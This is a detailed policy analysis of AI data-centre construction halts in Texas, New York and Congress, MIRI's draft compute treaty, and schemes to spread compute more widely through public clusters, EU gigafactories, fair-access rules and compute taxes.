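On 3 August, Texas Governor Greg Abbott told the state's electricity regulators and its grid operator, ERCOT, to stop approving new connections until they had audited every data centre waiting for one. News reports have described the order as a moratorium, a pause on approvals and a "construction pause", but it did not ban construction. ERCOT had requests for about 474 GW of new demand, roughly 90% of it from data centres (KSL, *Texas governor orders pause on new data center approvals pending audit*). The total is more than five times the Texas grid's record demand.

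The order did not affect data centres that were already operating (Linklaters, *Texas hits pause on new data center grid connections*). It could delay about 300 large projects but left out many others (KERA News, 2026, *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals*). A site that generated all its own power, for example, would not need a grid connection. On 21 September Abbott also told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits to data centres (Cobler, 2026, *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers*). This covered much of what the order had left out, since gas turbines normally need an air permit.

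The environmental pause was incomplete at first, and it ended early. The Gilmer Mirror's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (2026) reports that in October two advocacy groups, Public Citizen and FracTracker Alliance, noticed that the regulator was still approving some construction permits. The regulator then suspended those permits, shut down its automated filing system and asked for applications on paper.

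Abbott lost re-election on 3 November to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised to keep approvals paused until the legislature passed new laws. Ten days later, his office told the environmental regulator that ERCOT had finished gathering information about effects on communities, and the regulator resumed reviewing permits. ERCOT did not plan to report its findings until 10 December, so Texas ended the environmental pause before regulators or residents could read the study that was supposed to justify it.

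### Halts meant to slow AI

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced their AI data center moratorium bill on 25 March 2026. In *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), Sanders' office says the bill is meant to slow AI development "to give democracy a chance to catch up".

Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* gives two separate definitions of an AI data centre. The first has no minimum size and covers any site that develops or runs AI models "at scale", a phrase the bill doesn't define. The second covers sites above 20 MW that either can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack or use liquid cooling. It identifies AI hardware fairly well, since ordinary racks use less than 20 kilowatts and racks of AI chips use far more.

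Construction and upgrades could not "commence or proceed", so work would also stop on half-built campuses. The halt would end only after Congress had passed laws to ensure that:

- the federal government approves AI products as safe and effective before their release;
- workers share in the economic gains, and policies prevent AI from displacing them from their jobs;
- new AI data centres do not raise consumers' bills or harm the environment, get no subsidies, create union jobs and need the approval of affected communities.

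One of those laws would also have to explicitly end the halt. In the meantime, the US would ban exports of chips and computers for large-scale AI to any country without comparable laws. Few countries, if any, would be exempt, because the US itself has no such laws.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues that superintelligence could cause human extinction, published a draft treaty in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a coalition led by the US and China. Its members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold, and supervise runs above 10²². Any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility where inspectors could monitor its use. Large clusters could keep running existing models.

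### Megawatts are a poor measure of AI training

| Measure | Size limit | New sites | Training at existing sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's order | 50 MW | State permits frozen | Allowed |
| Maine's vetoed bill | Above 20 MW | Paused for 18 months | Allowed |
| Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill | None for AI "at scale"; otherwise above 20 MW with dense or liquid-cooled racks | Stopped, along with upgrades | Allowed |
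| MIRI's draft treaty | 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities | Allowed if monitored | Banned above 10²⁴ FLOP |

New York's order treats a data center that streams films the same as one that trains a frontier model if both use the same amount of power. That makes sense for protecting the grid, which has to supply both. The order exempts sites used mainly for manufacturing, education, medical care or research. Its examples of research are quantum computing and biomedicine, but a frontier developer could try to argue that training a model is research too.

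A power limit would also still allow large training runs. A 49 MW data centre would have about 40 MW left for computing after cooling, enough for nearly 50,000 H100-equivalents at Colossus 2's ratio of chips to power. Running at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, these chips could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about two months, enough to meet the training-compute threshold for models in California's and New York's AI safety laws. A developer could also build 21 such sites on separate pieces of land, with more than a gigawatt in total. Together they would draw as much power from the grid as one giant site, but none would reach the limit.

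An even larger gap is that a construction pause would not limit training at existing sites. If construction stopped everywhere, SpaceXAI could still use Colossus 2 for a 100-day run with 15 times the compute of Grok 4's, assuming the site ran at 30% of its peak 8-bit speed. The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill would not forbid this, although its purpose is to slow AI. It would require quarterly reports on every AI data centre's water, energy, emissions, noise and wages, but not on its number of chips, its training compute or the names of its models.

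A construction halt could still slow AI over time. The record site's power has been growing about 2.3-fold a year. Its computing capacity has been growing faster, about 3.3-fold a year, because newer chips do about 1.4 times as much calculation per watt each year. Gundlach and colleagues assume that better training methods multiply this growth by another 2.8. Effective compute, which counts both calculation and better methods, would then grow as follows:

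| | Growth in effective compute per year | Time to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| No halt | about 9-fold | 12 months |
| No extra power, but owners can replace old chips | about 4-fold | 20 months |
| No extra power and no new chips | 2.8-fold | 27 months |

Barring upgrades therefore matters a good deal, and the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill does bar them. But even under the strictest halt in the table, progress would continue at nearly half its former speed. The halt might slow progress more, because developers need chips for the experiments that improve their methods. In the first year or two it would probably slow progress less, because developers could make their largest runs many times bigger by moving chips from other work. A run the size of Grok 4's would occupy only a small part of OpenAI's chips.

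MIRI's proposed treaty is much closer to what someone who fears the models would want. Its limit of 10²⁴ FLOP on training would restrict models far more than a limit on buildings, since Colossus 2 could reach it in about 20 minutes at 30% of peak speed. The draft also restricts research into more efficient training, because otherwise developers could build stronger models every year within the limit. The treaty would do almost nothing for residents near a turbine, though, because existing clusters could still be used to answer requests day and night.

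### Time, bargaining power and easy checks

Supporters of a halt argue that lawmakers should finish the rules before more data centres are built, because the buildings will stand for decades. New York has a good case for a halt on these grounds, because the state has a definite task and needs information to do it. Fengqi You, an engineer at Cornell University, told Randolph that getting reliable data was the hardest part of regulating data centres. Figures on the water and power use of individual sites are often unpublished or inconsistent.

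The argument is weaker when the halt has no end date. Nobody can guarantee that a gigawatt campus will never raise a consumer's bill or harm the environment, so a strict reading of the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez conditions might rule out every large site. Congress would also have to agree on AI safety, employment and the distribution of wealth. If it remained deadlocked, the halt would become permanent without a vote to make it so. Supporters could answer that companies would wait out a fixed deadline. A halt that expires unless lawmakers vote to renew it would keep some of the pressure on companies and make lawmakers answerable for the delay.

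A halt also shifts the pressure to make a deal onto the developer. In Saline, the township faced ruin if it refused, and the developer could afford to sue. Under a moratorium, the developer loses money while it waits. SpaceX's original contract with Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month, so a developer that opened a similar amount of capacity a year late would forgo $15 billion in rent. It could make large concessions to the public and still be better off than if it had waited.

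Texas offers some evidence that states can get information from developers by threatening to withhold approval. Governor Abbott ordered regulators to deny any project that did not cooperate with the audit, and by early November ERCOT had answers from 93% of the 465 projects it had asked about community impacts. Companies might have provided some of this information anyway, but the power to withhold a grid connection gives a state unusually strong leverage. Maine's experience was less encouraging for supporters of a pause. Its proposed statewide pause failed over one project in a struggling town, because legislators would not exempt the project and the governor would not sign the bill without an exemption.

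Supporters also point out that a construction halt is easy to check, because nobody can hide a gigawatt campus. The Texas leak fits this argument, even though the regulator made a mistake. Two advocacy groups were able to notice the mistake because permits leave records that outsiders can inspect, and the regulator then acted.

A treaty that monitors small clusters is much harder to verify. Sixteen H100s use about 20 kilowatts, 1/2,500 of New York's limit, and have less than a tenth of the computing capacity of a modern Nvidia rack. Satellites would not find them, so inspectors would have to trace chips from the factories and monitor what large numbers of them are running. MIRI acknowledges that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement.

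### Would companies build somewhere else?

Opponents' simplest objection is that a halt moves data centres without reducing their number. This matters little to a state that is protecting its own wells and power lines. New York will have succeeded if a badly planned site goes somewhere that can better support it. But a move can increase the total harm. Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues estimate that a site's electricity causes about four and a half times as much local air-pollution damage on the dirtiest regional grid as on the cleanest.

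A state halt does almost nothing to slow AI if developers can build in another state, because a model trained in Ohio is available in New York the same day. New York's order is also weak evidence about what a halt would do in Indiana or Tennessee, because New York had few frontier sites to lose. ABC News reports that the state had not attracted the largest data centres.

Companies will find it harder to relocate if halts spread. The day after Hochul signed her order, Long and Webb (2026) reported in *‘I wouldn't call it panic’* that AI advocates feared it would embolden Democrats elsewhere to restrict data centres. Within three weeks, the Republican governor of Texas, one of the industry's favourite states, had paused approvals. The timing does not show that New York influenced him, since he was also facing angry voters, but a company that wanted to avoid New York's rules could no longer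 count on building in Texas.

A national halt could push construction abroad. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum compared a moratorium to waving a "surrender flag" to China, and Democratic Senator John Fetterman agreed (Daly, 2026, *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*). In response, the bill's sponsors point to its export ban, which would keep American chips from foreign sites until their governments passed similar laws.

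The ban would probably slow construction in countries that depend on Nvidia, but China also makes its own chips. The five American hyperscalers own about 14 times as much AI compute as Chinese companies do. If the hyperscalers' stock stayed fixed and China's tripled every year, as the world's did in 2025, China would catch up in about two and a half years. China would struggle to expand its stock that fast without foreign chips, so the American lead might last much longer. China would therefore not take the lead in compute during a short American pause, but it might during an indefinite one.

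The bill quotes leaders of AI companies as supporters of a slowdown, but their support is conditional. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would back a pause if he knew that other countries and companies were pausing too, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic also made his support conditional on other countries slowing down. An export ban puts pressure on other countries but doesn't assure either man that they will slow down. A treaty with inspections could provide that assurance, which is the main reason to prefer a treaty to a national halt, though it would be far harder to achieve.

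### Who would gain from a halt?

A construction halt protects companies that already have data centres. If nobody can build a new one, existing space becomes scarcer and its owners can charge more. A new AI developer would have to rent from the hyperscalers, some of which sell competing models. Even Loudoun County's pause could help the companies already there, because it limits competition from new buildings.

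However, a halt would also stop the owners of the largest clusters from expanding them. OpenAI and Anthropic would find it harder to keep increasing their share of the world's compute, because they could grow only by renting or buying capacity from others. They might still outbid smaller customers, so whether a halt increases concentration depends on who gets the existing chips. Lawmakers could influence that by requiring cluster owners to reserve some capacity for universities and small companies, but the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill contains no such rule.

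A halt also delays benefits. Existing services could continue because operating sites would stay open, but growing demand would make them more expensive or force companies to ration them. Better models might arrive later, along with any medical or scientific discoveries that depend on them. Some benefits are local, and the prospect of a new employer in Jay was the reason for Mills's veto.

People who fear catastrophe reply that a delay sacrifices little compared with the harm it might prevent. The bill quotes the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton as putting the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10–20%. With 8 billion people alive, lowering that chance by even a tenth of a percentage point would save 8 million lives in expectation, which could outweigh a year's delay in many useful products. But this argument works only if the pause lowers the risk. Developers could spend the year training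 stronger models at existing sites, in which case society would wait longer for useful products and gain little safety. Supporters of a construction halt therefore need to explain what would make AI safer during the halt.

### Would progress jump when the halt ended?

Another objection is that unused compute would build up during a pause and progress would leap ahead afterwards. Researchers often call this buildup a compute overhang. Suppose governments banned larger training runs for two years but let companies keep building clusters. If the stock of chips tripled each year, developers would have nine times as many when the ban ended and could use them immediately. The first models after the pause might be far more capable than the last ones before it, and regulators would have no experience of anything in between.

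OpenAI may have had a small overhang, if gw is right that accumulated research and spare compute explain the sudden fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss. Nobody imposed a pause on OpenAI, and other explanations also fit the data, so this example only illustrates how an overhang could lead to a sudden jump in progress.

Lifting a construction halt would cause a smaller jump in AI capabilities than lifting a training ban. Stockpiled chips cannot be used without power and cooling, and a large campus takes a year or more to build. Chipmakers would also produce fewer chips if their customers had nowhere to install them. Developers would keep using better methods at their existing sites, which means the halt would do little to slow AI but would also leave fewer improvements to apply when it ended.

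After a training ban, developers would reach a given capability later than they would have without the ban, or at about the same time, but with less warning. A ban could still be worse overall if people learn mainly by living with each new generation of models, because society would miss some generations. Governments could make the jump in capability smaller by raising the limit on training compute in steps, for example by doubling it every six months and testing the new models before each increase.

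### Washington's position

The Trump administration opposes a moratorium and treats data centres as essential to the economy and national security. It has responded to rising electricity bills with the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, under which Google, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle, xAI, OpenAI and Amazon agreed in March to build or buy new power generation for their data centres and pay for grid upgrades. *WATCH LIVE* (Rowe, 2026) reported in July that Trump was expected to announce the signatures of 23 governors.

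The pledge is voluntary, and it addresses bills better than other harms. A company that brings its own power may use gas turbines, as xAI did in Southaven. You warned Randolph about the same risk in New York, where on-site generation could worsen air pollution unless the state regulates the source.

Most members of Congress in both parties have rejected a moratorium, and Daly reported that the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill was unlikely to advance. The House has overwhelmingly passed a milder measure, according to News From The States' *Trump likes data centers. Congress seems stuck* (2026). That measure would require state regulators to consider making data centres cover the cost of their electricity, but the regulators could decide not to.

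By early December 2026, Congress had passed no law to override state or local limits on data centres. In a December 2025 executive order, Trump told officials to draft a law overriding state AI rules, but to exclude state laws on data-centre infrastructure, apart from general permitting reforms. In its March 2026 blueprint, the White House again asked Congress to override state AI laws it considered too burdensome. The draft Great American AI Act targets state laws on AI model development, so a limit on large buildings would probably remain in force if it passed.

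State governments could override town bans on data centres, as the promised challenge to the San Marcos ban would try to do. Reason's *Federalism will save the data centers* (2026) argues that state overrides worked for housing but are unlikely to work for data centres, because they are so unpopular.

If Congress overrides state laws on AI models but leaves states their power over construction, a state worried about what a company trains could no longer require a safety plan, and would have to rely on the less precise tool of refusing building permits. More states might then try to slow AI by blocking new data centers, even though companies could keep training in the ones they already have.

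## Would spreading compute more widely be better?

A halt on construction would leave existing chips with the companies that own them. Governments could instead try to spread compute more widely by funding public clusters, requiring cloud companies to treat customers fairly, or taxing the largest owners.

Each of these faces the same dilemma. If a few organisations hold most of the world's compute, they can use it to gain power over everyone else. If many hold enough to build a dangerous model, more of them may misuse it, regulators have more to watch, and rivals may race each other.

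### More developers, more mistakes

Suppose a model is too dangerous to release, and every developer able to build it tests it honestly but has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding that it is safe. With five developers, the chance that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. With 50 developers, it is 92%. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse, because the most optimistic developer decides for everyone. The calculation assumes that developers make mistakes independently. Developers that share their tests and warnings would do better, though they might then all make the same mistake.

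Competition can also make developers less careful. Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a race in which each team can skip safety work to go faster. They found that adding teams can increase the danger, especially when taking risks helps a team more than skill does.

Both arguments are about developers that can reach the frontier, which a biology department with eight chips can't do. The size of each share of compute therefore matters as much as the number of shares. Dividing a cluster among thousands of researchers would help science but create no new frontier developers, so it would neither intensify a race nor give the large companies a new rival. Adding twenty frontier developers would limit those companies' power but bring all the dangers of a race.

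### Are a few companies easier to watch?

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, treats concentration as an advantage because regulators can focus on the five to ten largest companies. He finds that the supply chain for AI chips is more concentrated than the one for nuclear materials. Each item that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has 6 to 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only 1 to 3.

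This gives governments leverage. They could let a company accumulate chips only if it announced its training runs in advance, opened its data centres to auditors and, later, got approval before the riskiest runs. Belfield accepts that the case would be much weaker if algorithms improved significantly or developers learned to train across many sites.

A regulator that can withhold chips from a reckless developer can also withhold them from one that criticises the government. A regulator may also rely on a company too much to regulate it, as the federal government's support for xAI in the Southaven lawsuit suggests. A government with twenty suppliers to choose from could be stricter with each.

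But having many companies doesn't guarantee an independent regulator, since small firms can lobby together. The risk of abuse is a better argument for limiting the regulator's power than for creating more frontier developers. For example, the law could require the regulator to publish its reasons and let companies appeal to a court.

### Public compute in the United States

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) connects American researchers and teachers with computing, data and models from government, universities and companies. The National Science Foundation (NSF) launched a pilot in January 2024. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that the pilot reached about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years.

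In September 2026, NSF awarded the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to turn the pilot into a permanent service. The award covers operations and coordination but not infrastructure such as chips, according to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*.

Bennet (2026) reports in *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure* that a separate $100 million NSF programme, announced in August, will pay for state and regional hubs, starting with ten. At $2 an hour, that would rent about 5,700 H100s for a year, and it is as much as Anthropic's original contract with SpaceX costs every two and a half days.

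In July, the US also pledged $5 billion for AI in government-backed science, although total federal research funding was due to fall in 2027 (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). Even if the full $5 billion were spent on compute, it would cover only four months of the same contract.

NAIRR also depends on the industry it offers an alternative to. NSF says the programme has more than 25 private partners, including major technology companies. Researchers may be reluctant to criticise companies whose chips they use.

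California has made less progress. SB 53, the state's AI safety law, includes plans for a public cloud cluster called CalCompute, to be housed at the University of California if possible. Under the text on Counsel Stack, a 14-member consortium has until 1 January 2027 to propose a design, a budget and rules for choosing users, but that section takes effect only once the legislature funds it. In March 2026 California Compute, a coalition that campaigns for the cluster, listed the money as pending and the consortium's members as not yet appointed. By July the coalition, which also calls itself CalCompute, was using its funding page to ask the public for $13,700, mostly to rent compute, so that it could write its own report.

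Some of the state's colleges have gone ahead without CalCompute and are setting up their own data centres and designing alternatives to ChatGPT, while still working with commercial providers (Echelman, 2026, *Why California’s universities are setting up their own AI data centers*). New York's universities have a consortium, Empire AI, with a $400 million budget, about 1% of the cost of Oracle's campus in Saline.

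### Europe's gigafactories

The European Union has a much larger plan. In July 2026 it invited bids for up to seven "AI gigafactories", four with at least 75,000 advanced chips each and three with at least 100,000, according to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026).

Despite the public money, companies will lead the projects. The EU and its member states promise to buy computing time, and a consortium uses that promise to help finance the site. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) explains that the EU's purchases are capped at 17% of the cost of a site's computing equipment, and that member states must at least match them. If both pay 17%, public bodies cover about a third of that cost and get a guaranteed share of the computing time.

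A smaller AI gigafactory can receive up to €100 million from the EU in a first phase and up to €400 million in a second, and a larger one twice as much, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *EU opens AI Gigafactories call to spur over EUR 30 billion*. Seven sites could therefore receive €5 billion, or €10 billion with matching national money. Private investors would add about €20 billion, according to DW (2026). But the EU has committed only the €1 billion for the first phase, and the other €4 billion depends on its next long-term budget.

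Bidding for the three larger sites closed on 3 December. EuroHPC JU moved the deadline for the four smaller ones to February 2027 because some governments needed more time to approve their share (EuroHPC JU, 2026, *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia*). Five companies, including Nokia and the telecoms operator Telia, have formed a Nordic-Baltic consortium (Stan, 2026, *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*). The winners should begin operating within 18 months of selection, so the first sites may open in 2028 (EuroHPC JU, 2026, *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call*).

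The EU wants the gigafactories to make Europe less dependent on American technology companies. Yet the tender lets hyperscalers become major customers, and Open Future points out that the services they run there may be exempt from the sites' sovereignty conditions. European demand may not fill the sites at first, so the operators need other customers to rent the spare capacity. The equipment will probably be foreign too. Ceccarelli (2026) says in *AI Chips and Systems for EU Compute Infrastructure* that virtually every AI chip in European data centres comes from a handful of suppliers outside the EU.

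### The public schemes beside the largest clusters

The table gives each scheme's compute in H100-equivalents. We assume that Europe buys chips like those in the first phase of Colossus 2, each about two and a half times as fast as an H100. The NAIRR figure comes from California Compute and is approximate.

| | H100-equivalents | Compared with Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| NAIRR pilot | about 5,000 | 0.3% |
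| One smaller gigafactory, first phase (25,000 chips) | about 63,000 | 4% |
| One smaller gigafactory, complete (75,000 chips) | about 190,000 | 13% |
| All seven gigafactories, complete | about 1.5 million | 100% |
| Colossus 2, November 2026 | 1.475 million | 100% |
| Stargate New Mexico, projected for late 2028 | about 5.1 million | 350% |

If all 900 NAIRR teams used the pilot's compute at once, each would have between five and six H100s, enough to study or adapt an open-weight model. If they instead pooled it to train one model, running the chips at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, they would need about two months to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP and almost eight years to match Grok 4's training compute. NAIRR therefore creates little danger of a new frontier race, but it also does little to limit the large companies' power.

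Europe's complete programme would match Colossus 2 as it stood in November 2026. By the time the sites are finished, faster chips might double their capacity to 3 million H100-equivalents, which is still less than 60% of the capacity projected for Stargate New Mexico. The gigafactories would also be divided among at least seven countries and many customers. One of them could support a serious European developer, but only if that developer got most of the site, leaving less for other researchers and small companies.

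Public compute can still be valuable at this scale. Independent researchers can use it to check companies' safety claims, and students can learn on machines they couldn't afford themselves. A public operator can also see who its users are and refuse suspicious jobs, so wider access can be supervised.

### Fair access to private clouds

Competition rules are meant to change how companies treat customers without redistributing chips. In the earlier example of a squeeze, a cloud company spent $4 on compute, charged a rival developer $9 for it and sold its own model's answers for $8. Suppose a regulator made it charge its own AI division $9 as well. The division would lose $1 and the cloud business would make $5, so the company would still make $4 and the rival would still lose money.

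A better rule would require a gap between the two prices large enough for an equally efficient rival to cover its costs. European courts already treat too small a gap as an abuse by a dominant company. The US Supreme Court rejected such a claim in 2009, in a case where the company had no duty to supply its rivals and hadn't sold below cost. Even in Europe, dominance would be hard to prove, since no single company owns most of the world's AI compute.

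Legislators could go further and ban the owners of large clusters from selling their own models. In 1906 Congress stopped American railways from carrying most goods they had produced themselves, because the railways could undercut other producers who needed the same tracks. A similar rule for AI would remove cluster owners' motive to squeeze rival developers. It would also force Google to give up either its models or most of its chips, but it would not make the clusters any smaller.

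Recent measures have been milder. The EU's Data Act, which began to apply in September 2025, phases out the fees that cloud companies charge customers for leaving. Britain's competition authority concluded in July 2025 that the country's cloud market was not working well and recommended a closer investigation of Amazon and Microsoft. Lower exit fees help a small business move its files, but they do much less for Anthropic, whose long cloud contracts oblige it to pay even if it leaves.

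Fair prices also don't produce more chips. During a shortage, someone has to go without, and a rule against discrimination doesn't determine whether that should be the customer who came last, the one who offered the least or the one with the least useful project. A regulator could reserve part of every large cluster for small customers, but then the regulator would be choosing who gets compute.

### Taxing compute

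A tax of 10 cents an hour on each H100-equivalent in use would add 5% to a rental price of $2 an hour. The tax on Colossus 2 would be about $1.3 billion a year if it ran constantly. A flat tax would not spread compute by itself, because it would also raise a start-up's compute costs by 5%.

The tax revenue could spread compute more widely, though. If the tax covered all the chips that the five hyperscalers owned at the end of 2025, it would pay to rent about 700,000 H100s at the same price, or 140 times the capacity of the NAIRR pilot. Renting that many at once would drive up the price, so a government would do better to collect part of the tax as computing time.

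Exempting the first 100,000 H100-equivalents from a tax would put the whole burden on the largest holders. They could split into smaller companies to avoid it, so the law would have to count affiliates together, as SB 53 does for revenue. Legislators would also have to decide whether to tax owners or users. A tax on owners would fall heavily on Oracle, which could pass it on to small customers. A tax on large users would fall on OpenAI and Anthropic, which own almost no compute.

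In 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested a "token tax" of perhaps 3% of what a company earns from its models. Governments could collect it easily because companies already report revenue. But it would miss a developer that kept its strongest model for internal use, the case that most worries people who fear a takeover.

Many American states do the opposite and subsidise large clusters. The tax break for the Saline campus alone is worth more each year than NSF is spending on its whole hub programme. A state that wants to spread compute could start by ending such breaks and spending the money on public access.

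### One project instead of many

Some proposals would concentrate frontier compute further and put it under shared control. Belfield suggests that the US, its allies and companies form a partnership to train frontier models at a few heavily guarded sites. He thinks this could be safer, more secure and more legitimate than projects run by large technology companies or one state. An international agency would check national rules, and a chip agreement would let only countries with approved rules import the best chips.

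One of his reasons is cost. He expected that a training run in 2030 might use 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP and need 5 GW of power and hundreds of billions of dollars, which almost no company could afford. That reason looks weaker now that the industry spends that much every year. His security argument has held up better, since a few guarded sites are easier to protect from spies than many commercial ones.

The partnership would start with a pilot, grow gradually and then absorb the remaining projects. That would end the race between its members, but it would also remove the protection that rival developers provide against a takeover, because whoever controlled the project would control the only frontier models in the alliance.

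Belfield leaves agreements with adversaries until last, so China's rivals would merge their best projects before China had any assurance about their plans. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a state in that position to consider sabotage. Inviting China earlier would reduce this danger, but the partners would have to share secrets with a government they don't trust.

### Does public ownership solve the problem of power?

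Moving compute from companies to the state can concentrate power further, because a government also commands the police and appoints many of the judges that even a company with a huge cluster has to obey. A head of state who wanted to replace officials with obedient AI would find it easier if the state already owned the chips.

Voters in a democracy can remove the government but not Google's management. However, elections come every few years, and a leader could secretly misuse a model between them. On Pettit's view, what matters is whether the people subject to this power can effectively contest it. If the president can dismiss a cluster's director at will, the cluster is hardly better than one whose director answers to shareholders. An independent board would be better if it published its decisions, heard appeals and needed the agreement of several institutions before it allowed the largest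 training runs.

The CalCompute law divides appointments to its consortium among the executive and both houses of the legislature, and reserves seats for labour and public-interest groups. But the consortium only designs the cluster, and it dissolves when it delivers its report. The law leaves open who would run the cluster and decide which projects get compute.

A joint project could give each member government a veto over large training runs and releases. That would make it hard for one leader to misuse the models, but one government could also block a useful medical model to win concessions in an unrelated dispute.

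### The neighbours of a public cluster

If a complete gigafactory with 100,000 chips used as much power per chip as Colossus 2, it would need about 220 MW for computing and 260–300 MW with cooling. The total with cooling is more than five times the level at which New York froze permits. In its tender, the EU asks bidders to show that they have enough power and to follow good practice on energy and water. Those conditions can reduce the harm, but a change of owner would not make the fans and transformers quieter. Dividing the programme among seven sites would mean that no town had a gigawatt campus, but seven towns instead of one would have a large data centre nearby.

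A public owner could treat its neighbours better than a private developer would, because it answers to voters and usually has to disclose more. But the University of California, CalCompute's preferred host, is generally exempt from local zoning and property tax. A town beside a large public cluster could therefore lose its vote on the site and the tax revenue that helps places like Loudoun County accept data centres.
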